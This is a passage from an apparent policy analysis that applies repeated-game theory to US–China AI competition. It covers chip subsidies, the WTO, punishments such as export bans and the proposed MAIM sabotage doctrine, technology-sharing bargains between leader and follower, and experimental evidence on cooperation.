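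If both governments subsidise, each pays A/5 per chip and gets 0.080A². Wang (2003) derives the general formulas behind these payoffs in *Export Subsidy Competition and the WTO Agreement*. The table lists the payoffs in multiples of A², with the United States' payoff first.

| | China pays nothing | China subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pays nothing** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.0625, 0.125 |
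| **United States subsidises** | 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.080, 0.080 |

In a repeated game, the grim-trigger threshold for δ is (0.125 − 0.111)/(0.125 − 0.080), or about 0.31. *Strategic Export Subsidies under Product Differentiation* (Brumand and Shahbazi, 2019) gives the same figure for equally competitive firms with identical products. A threat to subsidise for one round in response is enough if δ is at least 0.45. So moderately patient governments that can see each other's subsidies could restrain them.

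When both governments subsidise their chipmakers, each firm's profit rises from 0.111A² to 0.160A², of which taxpayers provide 0.080A². Chipmakers on both sides therefore have a reason to lobby against mutual restraint.

### When one country's firm is far ahead

The threshold of 0.31 applies to equal firms. Collie (1993), in *Profit-Shifting Export Subsidies and the Sustainability of Free Trade*, showed that restraint can last if the countries are similar and patient enough, but that a country with a very competitive firm may prefer a subsidy war. Brumand and Shahbazi put the turning point at about 2.15 to 1 for identical products. In their model this is also the ratio of the two firms' exports without subsidies. The formulas give these thresholds:

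| Leading firm's exports relative to its rival's | Lowest δ for the leader's government | Lowest δ for the follower's government |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 times | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 2 times | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| More than 2.15 times | None is high enough | About 0.15 or less |

With subsidies, the leader's government is harder to restrain than the follower's, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model of a pause the follower is harder to restrain. If American chipmakers outsold China's abroad by a margin close to the five-to-one gap in computing capacity, the threat of Chinese subsidies alone would not persuade the United States to end its own. Tariffs can make the follower the harder one to restrain. In *Trade Wars under Oligopoly* (Collie, 2019), where countries use both tariffs and export subsidies, the country with the weaker firm may win a trade war if the firms are unequal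 enough.

### What the chip example leaves out

Subsidies benefit buyers in the third country by making chips cheaper. When both governments subsidise, the buyers' benefit, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, rises from 0.222A² to 0.320A². This increase exceeds the two exporters' combined loss of 0.062A², so the world as a whole is better off, as Wang shows. An agreement between the two exporting governments to restrain subsidies is therefore like a cartel, in that it benefits the exporters at the buyers' expense.

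The United States and China also buy chips. With half of the buyers in each country and subsidies unchanged, each country would get 0.240A² if both subsidised and 0.222A² if neither did, so the game would be a deadlock.

Whether a government gains from a subsidy also depends on how firms compete. Spencer and Brander point out that when firms compete on price, a government usually gains by taxing its firm's exports instead of subsidising them. The tax raises the firm's price, which lets its rival charge more too. The chip example therefore fits chipmakers, which must plan factory capacity years ahead, better than companies that sell access to AI models at published prices.

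Research subsidies can benefit both countries when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In Hashimzade and Sun's model, each government has a reason to raise its subsidy when the other does. Both countries gain if the benefits of wide adoption are strong and the two products compete only weakly or complement each other. When the products competed more closely, the exporting country lost in every case they calculated for that degree of competition. Two countries selling rival AI chips to the same customers look more like this second case.

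A subsidy that loses money can still be worthwhile for security. A government that wants a domestic chip supply in wartime will not give it up to save 0.031A², the difference in payoff between mutual restraint and mutual subsidy.

### When does cheaper computing make AI safer?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

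Suppose that 1 percent more computing for safety improves a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by a percent, and 1 percent more computing for performance improves performance by b percent. Each 1 percent of extra performance in turn worsens the odds of avoiding disaster by t percent. For identical developers, cheaper computing raises safety if

t < a/b

and lowers it if t is greater than a/b. With a = b = ½, the dividing line is t = 1. A developer that doubles both kinds of computing then improves its odds by 19 percent if t is ½, but worsens them by 16 percent if t is 1½. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety responds to computing than on how performance does, so nobody knows on which side of the line advanced AI falls.

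A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its competitors fall too far behind to pressure it and it can afford plenty of safety work. This holds only if the size of the prize is fixed. A developer that valued higher performance for its own sake might keep spending on it after its rivals had dropped out. And if China matched an American subsidy, computing would be cheaper for both sides and the race would stay close.

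Smaller subsidies have less predictable effects. When gains in performance greatly reduce safety, helping the less productive developer catch up encourages both to neglect safety. Subsidizing the more productive one is better, but if the loss of safety is large enough, it is best to subsidize neither. Even a subsidy to a somewhat more careful developer can backfire, because its competitor neglects safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them, and the developers in their model choose only once.

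A ban on all AI subsidies could stop payments that reduce danger. Two governments might instead limit support for chips and data centres while allowing support for safety research. But a laboratory that receives public money for safety tests can move its own money from tests to training. The exemption would have to require the laboratory to maintain its own safety spending, and inspectors would have to check this in its accounts.

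### Answering subsidies with subsidies

*Great Power Competition, Technology Substitution and Industrial Policy Coopetition* (2025) applies repeated-game theory to industrial policy in general. In its model, a country benefits from its share of advanced technology, from trade, from the security that strategic industries provide and from being ahead of its rival. The model does not include the cost to taxpayers. A single round of the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

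Let m be the combined weight of the technology, trade and security benefits, and g the weight of being ahead. Under tit-for-tat, the model's condition for restraint is

δ ≥ ½ + m/g.

If m is more than half of g, no discount factor (δ) is high enough to sustain cooperation, so endless repetition does not guarantee it. For the United States, the researchers estimate that m is 12.6, g is 42, and the minimum δ for cooperation is 0.80. For China, the minimum is 0.78. Both are well above the baseline δ of 0.6.

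The researchers conclude that cooperation becomes harder as strategic industries grow, because governments then see each other's policies as security threats. But with their numbers, doubling the American share of such industries raises the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.81. They built the weights from indirect measures, such as a country's position in trade networks and its military spending, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

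The paper also models a rival that may not retaliate. In its simulation, punishments shorter than four rounds never deter, and even very long ones require a discount factor (δ) of about 0.76. These figures match the model's formulas if the rival retaliates half the time. At the paper's main estimate of a 74 percent chance of retaliation, a permanent punishment works when δ is at least 0.68, and a three-round punishment works when it is at least 0.85.

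Short punishments do worse here than in the chip example because cheating is more profitable. One round of cheating gains the United States 1.6 times what it loses in a round of mutual competition, compared with less than 0.5 times in the chip example.

Evenett and colleagues found that when one major economy subsidises an industry, another does the same within a year 73.8 percent of the time on average. This is weak evidence that retaliation restrains anyone. The same pattern would appear if both governments always subsidised whatever seemed important, or if each responded separately to a new technology.

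### Subsidies without a cheque

A rival can read about a grant in a budget or a company's accounts. Support is harder to spot when the state undercharges a company or overpays it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour is worth $175 million a year. A state bank that lends $10 billion at 3 percent when private lenders would charge 6 percent gives the borrower a subsidy of $300 million a year. To prove either subsidy, inspectors need to know what the company would have paid without the government's help, and where the state owns the banks and the grid, there may be no market price to compare.

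Cheap land raises the same difficulty. When a government buys shares in a chipmaker, the subsidy is the amount it pays beyond what a private investor would have paid. A defence ministry can overpay for computing under a secret contract, and some of that money may support the supplier's civilian models.

In the chip example, China couldn't tell from sales figures whether the American firm was secretly receiving a subsidy. A subsidy of A/4 per chip would lower the price and raise American exports by half, but a manufacturing improvement that cut the firm's costs by A/4 per chip would have exactly the same effect. China would face the same uncertainty as a firm in Green and Porter's cartel.

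Late discovery matters less for subsidies than for secret training runs, as long as the subsidies leave no lasting advantage. At δ = 0.9, the threat of a permanent subsidy war deters cheating in the chip example even if governments take 11 rounds to discover it. But a subsidised factory or data centre keeps running after the payments stop, so governments would need to discover construction subsidies sooner.

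### Monitoring and retaliation at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) already combines reporting with limited retaliation. Its subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. Members must report other subsidies they give to particular companies or industries, and can challenge another member's subsidies that harm them. Mrázová (2010), in *Trade agreements when profits matter*, gives a repeated-game reason for the ban on export subsidies: countries can enforce an agreement by mutual threat more easily when it leaves them only import tariffs.

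If subsidised imports injure a domestic industry, the importing country can impose a countervailing duty no larger than the subsidy. This limit keeps a dispute from escalating, but it also makes the duty a weak deterrent. A duty that only cancels the subsidy leaves the cheater no worse off than if it had complied, so a government with some chance of escaping detection has reason to subsidise. The duty also protects only the importer's own market. In the chip example, the importing country has no chipmaker to protect and benefits from the low price, so it would not impose a duty.

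A member can also bring a dispute and, if it wins, ask for permission to retaliate. Canada and Brazil began accusing each other of subsidising aircraft exports in 1996, and the cases were still going on when Wang wrote in 2003. A further problem for AI disputes is that the subsidies agreement covers goods such as chips but not services such as access to a model.

World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) reports that by 30 April 2026, 100 of the WTO's 166 members had not submitted their 2025 subsidy reports, and 80 had still not submitted those for 2021. In October the chair of the WTO's subsidies committee again expressed serious concern about reporting, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). Some governments may lack the staff to report, and the WTO has organised workshops for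 officials from poorer members. Because more than half of the members are late, a missing report is weak evidence of cheating.

The WTO's system for settling disputes has been weaker since 2019, when its appeals body stopped functioning because members could not agree on new appointments. A country that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to this empty body. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. Many countries choose not to do this, and members still bring cases. In September 2026 the WTO set up a panel on Russia's claim that free emissions permits for European companies are an export subsidy, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). But the WTO's General Council met in October and made no decisions on reform, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council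 Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

In a dispute over AI chips, the United States or China could therefore block a ruling against it as long as the appeals body remains empty. The other could still impose countervailing duties on chips it imports, or retaliate more widely without the WTO's permission. Either way, each government would judge its rival's subsidies for itself.

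## What can be threatened or offered besides a return to racing?

A government that finds an illegal subsidy can put a duty on the subsidised goods. In most of the models so far, players can respond to a secret training run only by racing, which endangers the country that does it and harms every other country as well as the cheat. In Gan's high-risk example, the leader at first stays paused even after catching the follower cheating. The problem is more extreme for an organisation devoted to safety, which, as Stafford and Trager point out, may be unable to credibly threaten anything that puts safety at risk.

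A better punishment than a return to racing would hurt the cheat but harm the punisher little enough that the punisher would carry it out. The punisher could also scale it to the size of the violation and reverse it once the violation stopped.

### Punishments that nobody wants to call off

Rivals may call off an endless race that hurts them both, as Farrell and Maskin warned. If China expects the United States to call it off, the threat of such a race won't deter China from cheating. The two economists think the usual theory is inconsistent on this point, because players who believe cooperation can last have no reason to abandon it after one of them cheats once.

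They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if both sides can never gain by switching from what it prescribes now to what it prescribes in some other situation. A punishment passes this test if it leaves the innocent side at least as well off as restraint does. One that does is the penalty described earlier, in which the cheat holds back for one round while its rival races. At δ = 0.9, the choices are worth the following:

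- The United States gets 25.7 by carrying out the punishment and 25 by waiving it, so it has no reason to show mercy.
- China gets 23.1 by accepting the punishment. If it races instead and still has to serve the penalty afterwards, it gets 21.8.
- Cheating in the first place is worth 24.0 to China, compared with 25 from restraint.

One round of this penalty deters cheating if δ is at least 0.37. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, used punishments from which the punisher profits to show that cooperation can survive renegotiation in a prisoner's dilemma. This disproved Farrell's conjecture that only permanent defection could. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accept the correction and add that cooperation is possible at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation. In the AI game, that means δ must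 be at least 0.32, although at the lowest values the penalty must sometimes last a second round.

The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case. Farrell and Maskin show that renegotiation does rule out some cooperative outcomes in most games, including repeated competition between two firms that choose how much to produce. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, later found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions.

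In an AI race, the penalty also has the drawback of letting the punisher race alone for a round. If that round could produce a decisive lead, the cheat might prefer an open race. With the payoffs used here, the cheat would prefer one if the chance of a decisive lead exceeded about 77 percent. The punisher's racing also adds to the danger for everyone, so governments have reason to look for punishments that don't involve racing.

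### Export controls, sanctions and trade

The table applies the four tests to the main options.

| Threat | Harm to the cheat | Cost to the punisher | Can it match the violation? | Can the punisher undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to racing | Large, but everyone suffers | Large | Poorly | Only if nobody has won or caused a disaster |
| Ban on chip exports | Large if the cheat relies on imports | Lost sales | Yes, by type and number of chips | Yes, but the cheat may have built its own industry |
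| Sanctions on a company | Depends on its foreign business | Usually small | Yes | Yes, if the law allows |
| Suspension of a trade deal | Potentially large | Potentially large | Yes | Often slowly |
| Sabotage | Delay or loss of a project | Risk of war | With difficulty | No |
| End of technology sharing | Large for a follower | Small | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a country faces a one-round export ban after each round in which it races. The ban lowers its payoff by F, and the other country keeps holding back. Racing for one round gains the country 0.7, so at δ = 0.9 the ban deters racing if 0.9F is at least 0.7, or F is at least 0.78. A four-round ban needs to lower the payoff by only 0.23 a round. Governments can therefore choose between a short, severe ban and a long, mild one.

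A ban also hurts the punisher, because its chipmakers lose customers. If ignoring one violation would lead to another in the next round, the punisher would lose 1.9 in that round, which is worth 1.71 now at δ = 0.9. It should therefore be willing to enforce a ban if its total loss from the ban is less than 1.71.

When the race can be won, a chip ban has an advantage over fines and financial sanctions because it slows the cheat down. In Han and colleagues' short race, retaliation failed partly because cutting corners in response did nothing to slow the rival. But an export ban stops only new chips, so the cheat can keep using those it already has. The secure chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could require an operating licence, which would let the other parties suspend chips already in use. However, Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit flaws in such a mechanism to restrict the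 other's chips in unexpected ways.

The threat of a ban deters cheating only if the other side expects to avoid the ban by complying. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how, in April 2025, the United States banned exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to satisfy earlier American controls. The United States wanted to keep China from obtaining computing power and was not responding to a Chinese violation of an AI agreement. From Beijing's side, a product that met the old rules had become illegal under new ones. Washington agreed to license sales again that July, which shows that a government can lift a ban quickly. But it is harder to persuade a customer that has been cut off once to depend on the supplier again, so the next threat will carry less weight.

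The United States and China can also withhold different goods. The United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them, while China refines most of the world's rare earths. An agreement confined to AI would give China few peaceful ways to punish the United States, but linking AI to trade in minerals would let China do so by restricting rare earth exports.

Linking issues can also let a strong agreement help enforce a weak one. In this invented example, a country that cheats on either agreement gains something now and expects to lose something later.

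| | Gain from cheating | Loss if the other side ends that agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreement | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Trade agreement | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The AI agreement fails on its own. If any violation ends both agreements, a country that cheats will cheat on both, and it still loses more than it gains. But if the loss from ending the trade agreement were only 0.4, the combined loss would be 0.9, too little to deter cheating, and linking the two would end a trade agreement that could have survived alone. A false alarm about a training run would also interrupt trade. Linking therefore works best for violations that inspectors can establish with confidence.

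A penalty can also outlive its purpose. In 1974 the United States Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on free emigration, through the Jackson–Vanik amendment. Congress didn't repeal the condition for Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. A country that expects a penalty to continue whatever it does has no reason to return to compliance.

### The threat of sabotage

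In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher threat. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. It would first secretly degrade the rival's training runs and, if necessary, destroy its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

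MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only in part, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise that MAIM is pre-emptive, since states would disrupt a project before it succeeded.

Pre-emptive sabotage could help most where the threat of racing is weakest, even if it sometimes failed. In the earlier example of a winnable race, a 65 percent chance that racing alone for one round would produce a decisive lead raised the lowest δ that sustains restraint to 0.91. If sabotage could prevent half of those breakthroughs, a δ of 0.47 would be enough. With an 80 percent chance, the threat of racing in response can't deter anyone, but adding the same sabotage would lower the threshold to 0.53. These figures assume that the threatened state would carry out the sabotage and that doing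 so wouldn't start a war.

Critics doubt both assumptions. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

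Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had named the practice. To make attacks less likely, they propose agreed steps of escalation, talks about limits and mutual inspection. Their answer depends on how superintelligence arrives. If one country could suddenly leap ahead, its rivals would have a strong motive to strike first. Mazarr instead expects thousands of small advances at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. In that case, a doctrine of sabotage would add a danger that the race alone would not create.

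Rehman and colleagues also question whether sabotage would hurt enough to deter a state. The state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. A countervailing duty that only cancels a subsidy has the same weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that its defiance would reveal its intentions. Having to protect the project would be a real disadvantage. But rivals could deter more effectively by offering something in return for restraint, so that a state that complied would be better off than one that had to be stopped.

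Wildeford and Delaney object that AI could imitate another country's methods so well that the victim of an attack would not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the prospect of sabotage deters regardless of who is responsible. That holds for the state deciding whether to build superintelligence, but the victim could still blame an innocent country, and a state that expects to escape blame may attack too readily.

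States would also have to decide what should trigger an attack. This is harder than recognizing a missile launch, because a laboratory approaches superintelligence gradually and can always take one more small step. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a limit at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. When another critic, David Abecassis, objected that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, they replied that most projections say it would take months or years. They also argue that limits need not be precise. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid.

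A vague limit is harder to justify when progress toward it is gradual and outsiders can't see it. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have much less information for judging how close a laboratory was to automating its research. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, although it is only preparing a national cloud service. Either side may also strike first because it fears that the other is about to make such a mistake.

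The threat of sabotage may also fail because the state that is behind doesn't see the danger. IAPS puts the chance that China will recognise what a decisive American lead would mean at about 70 percent, and sabotage is a later step in the argument. IAPS also doubts that even a superintelligent attacker could disable every nuclear warhead. If it couldn't, falling behind would be less catastrophic than MAIM assumes, and a state would have less reason to risk war to prevent it.

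Both camps want stability but recommend opposite precautions. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, and that the United States protect, disperse and hide its facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry resilient. Protection would reduce the temptation to strike early. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hidden and scattered data centres would also be harder to inspect, so following Mazarr's advice fully would make a verified agreement harder to reach.

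### When one side is far ahead

All these threats work only if each country can harm the other. A follower a few months behind, like the one in Gan's example, can threaten to resume the race, but a follower ten years behind can't, because the leader would win anyway.

What the leader gives up depends on the bargain. If both stop where they are, the leader keeps its lead and the follower loses its chance to overtake. If the leader waits for the follower, the leader loses the profits that its lead would have brought. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* therefore describes a pacing equilibrium in which the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold before it pauses. Any lasting bargain between unequal rivals has to compensate the follower for abstaining and give the leader a reason to keep providing that compensation.

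Stafford and Trager propose offering knowledge as a reward. In their model, two states decide each round whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Each new discovery by the more advanced state might be transformative AI, which ends the race and then benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later round. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of those that only it has.

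Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the distance between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts research, both permanently return to their non-cooperative strategies.

The follower saves the cost of research and doesn't repeat the leader's accidents, because it receives only technology the leader has already tested. The leader is certain to win and no longer has to fear accidents caused by the follower.

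In one of their examples, δ is 0.95 and doing research subtracts 1 from a state's payoff each round. Research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and each discovery by the more advanced state has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. For each state that does research, accidents subtract an average of 0.25 from both states' payoffs. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and the breakthrough gives the winner 1 a round and the loser −4.

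| Follower's distance behind | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would abstain | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would rather withhold | Would abstain | Race |

A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader further ahead gains 0.45 in every later round by withholding one discovery, worth 8.55 altogether. It would lose only about 6.4 in a race against a follower with no chance of winning. Of this, 2.7 comes from the follower's accidents and 3.7 from the follower making discoveries slightly faster than the leader would have shared them. The leader therefore shares only if a race would also bring a real risk of defeat, and that risk becomes too small once the follower is three discoveries behind.

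Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The effect depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. The model's formulas imply that, with the other numbers unchanged, a follower far enough behind gives up without any bargain if discoveries are worth less than about 0.33 a round. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, that follower would keep racing, but the leader would share however large the gap, to avoid the accidents. Above 0.5, only a follower close enough to be dangerous can get a bargain, and if discoveries are valuable enough, no follower can.

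Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. In the example, if the loser of the race suffered only 1 a round instead of 4, the follower would abstain at any distance, but the leader wouldn't share at any distance, because it would have less to fear from defeat.

### Why cash can fail where sharing works

A leader might prefer to pay the follower not to do research. If it pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and race. If it pays in instalments, its lead grows while the follower stands still, and the leader stops paying once the follower can no longer compete. The follower foresees this and starts racing just before that point. The leader foresees that and stops paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the agreement fails from the start. Shared knowledge avoids this because the follower stays close enough to return to the race.

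Cash isn't always worse than sharing. Stafford and Trager find cases in which only payments work, and if discoveries come slowly, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the follower. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away. They also mention compensating the follower by letting it use the leader's AI without learning how it works. This doesn't help the follower build its own AI, so it seems likely to fail for the same reason as cash. Cheap access to American models, for example, would make China richer but would not preserve its ability to compete.

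The bargain can also hold under imperfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager first consider a follower that can do research in secret. Openly using its discoveries would expose the research, as would an accident. Cheating is tempting because the follower keeps receiving the leader's technology and can't fall further behind. In their computations, cheating still isn't worthwhile in some cases, such as when the breakthrough is probably many rounds away or when accidents are likely or damaging.

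In the other version, the follower can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. The leader now has to share one discovery on a fixed schedule, whatever its progress. If bad luck leaves it with nothing new to share, the follower can't tell this from cheating and ends the agreement. The bargain is still an equilibrium for some parameter values. Each version hides only one side's conduct, so neither shows what would happen if both sides could cheat unseen. The results also rest largely on numerical calculations.

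For AI, the hard question is what the leader should share. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Sharing old research keeps the follower's threat credible, but it also gives the leader less time to respond if the follower cheats. In Gan's model, the follower makes most of its early progress by learning what the leader already knows. Sharing safety methods would be less risky, but it would do less to keep the follower competitive.

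States have shared safety technology with rivals before. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding studies how the United States gave basic nuclear safety and security technology to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and complex technology to Russia from 1994, but withheld complex technology from China and Pakistan. He concludes that the features of the technology and how it is transferred matter, as well as the motives for sharing it. An AI agreement that promised "safety technology" in general would still leave states to work out which technology to share and how.

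### More than two players

At least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone are developing frontier models, according to AI Frontiers. If all of them raced whenever one cheated, the laboratories that had complied would suffer along with the cheater, and false alarms would become more frequent.

Suppose each laboratory has its own alarm, with the same 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 50 percent chance of detection as before. If any alarm goes off, everyone races for a fixed number of rounds. The payoffs and δ = 0.9 stay the same.

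| Laboratories | Chance of at least one false alarm per round | Shortest punishment that deters | Average value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2 rounds | 2.29 |
| 5 | 23% | 3 rounds | 1.97 |
| 10 | 40% | 8 rounds | 1.49 |

With ten laboratories, restraint yields only half a point more than permanent racing. The punishment has to be longer because another laboratory may well set off an alarm anyway, so cheating adds less to the risk of punishment. A punishment aimed at one laboratory doesn't have this problem.

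Exclusion is one such punishment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for laboratories to share computing power and data, and charges a fee equal to the added risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that goes around the intermediary loses access to future deals. In the model, this threat is enough to stop laboratories from bypassing it, provided direct deals are expensive to arrange and sharing is worth much more than the fee. The threat would be weakest against a laboratory with enough computing power not to need partners.

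Stafford and Trager suggest that even a safety-minded outsider could threaten to help the safest developer if any other developer raced unsafely. If the others believed the threat, the outsider might never have to provide the help. A third country with spare data centres could make this threat without doing anything dangerous itself.

Third countries can also undermine a punishment. When one supplier stops selling to a country that cheats, another can sell to it instead, and every country that joins a sanction would rather others bore the cost. A chip embargo therefore needs the agreement of every country that makes advanced chips or the equipment to produce them.

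Restraint by a single laboratory achieves little when many others continue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories that each count only their own share of the common danger but keep the full benefit of moving faster. A common rule reduces the risk much more than one laboratory's restraint. Governments could also make winning less valuable. In the model's main calibration, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 percent of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace. Removing it would close only 39 percent of the gap if the laboratories already took full account of the danger to one another.

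Governments can simplify the game by accepting penalties for violations by any company on their territory. If the United States and China both do this, each has a reason to police its companies, and the international bargain again has two main parties. This works less well for open-weight developers, because a government can punish the company that released a model but can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

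Open release can also reduce the incentive to race. In the three-laboratory model, open source aligns each laboratory's interests with those of the group if every finding reaches every laboratory at once, because nobody can then gain a lead. But open release weakens a technology-sharing bargain, since a leader can't trade discoveries for a follower's restraint if the follower can download them for free.

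## What do experiments and past arms control show?

Economists have tested repeated-game theory by paying people to play. In the usual method, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978, a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. The players know the probability of another round, which serves as δ.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied how people play after plenty of practice. They had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new randomly drawn partner for every game. The economists fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, varied R, and set the chance of another round at either 50 or 75 percent.

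| Payoff from mutual cooperation (R) | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Lowest δ at which cooperation is risk dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The equilibrium threshold is the grim-trigger condition. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger does better than permanent defection against a partner who is equally likely to be playing either one. That requires

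δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

When the chance of another round (δ) was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, the students learned to defect. When cooperation was an equilibrium, it could still stay low even after long experience. Risk dominance raised cooperation on average, but in several sessions cooperation fell and ended far from complete. Students cooperated at high rates only when both R and δ were high enough.

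The sucker's payoff, S, affects how risky cooperation is, although it does not appear in the grim-trigger condition because two players who both cooperate never receive it. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo in which changing S alone changed how much people cooperated. With the payoffs used for the AI race, restraint is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.32 and risk dominant once δ reaches 0.42. If a country expected to suffer badly from being left behind for one round, so that S fell from 0.6 to −2, the first threshold would stay at 0.32 but the second would rise to 0.71.

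In a later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimated how the payoffs and the chance of another round affect the share of players who cooperate in the first round. The table gives their estimates for a game in which T − R and P − S are each half of R − P.

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% | 89.5% |
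|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People who are new to the game hardly respond to the chance of another round, but after fifteen games it makes a difference of 61 percentage points in how often they cooperate.

The payoffs for the AI race are slightly more favorable to cooperation than these. At δ = 0.9, the same equations predict that 64 percent of players would start with restraint in their first game and 84 percent in their fifteenth. The United States and China will have only one AI race, so the lower figure is more relevant, although their long dealings over arms and trade may count as practice. If two players each have an independent 64 percent chance of starting with restraint, both do so only 41 percent of the time. Theory alone would suggest that restraint is easy to sustain here, since δ is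 almost three times the grim-trigger threshold.

### An AI race played for money

In these laboratory games every round starts over, so no player can build a lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports a game in which progress accumulates. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved a player one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved a player 1.5 steps.

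The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

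Each round on its own is the deadlock described earlier, but the prize and the risk of a setback change the payoffs over the whole race. The paper's formulas give the following expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
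| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

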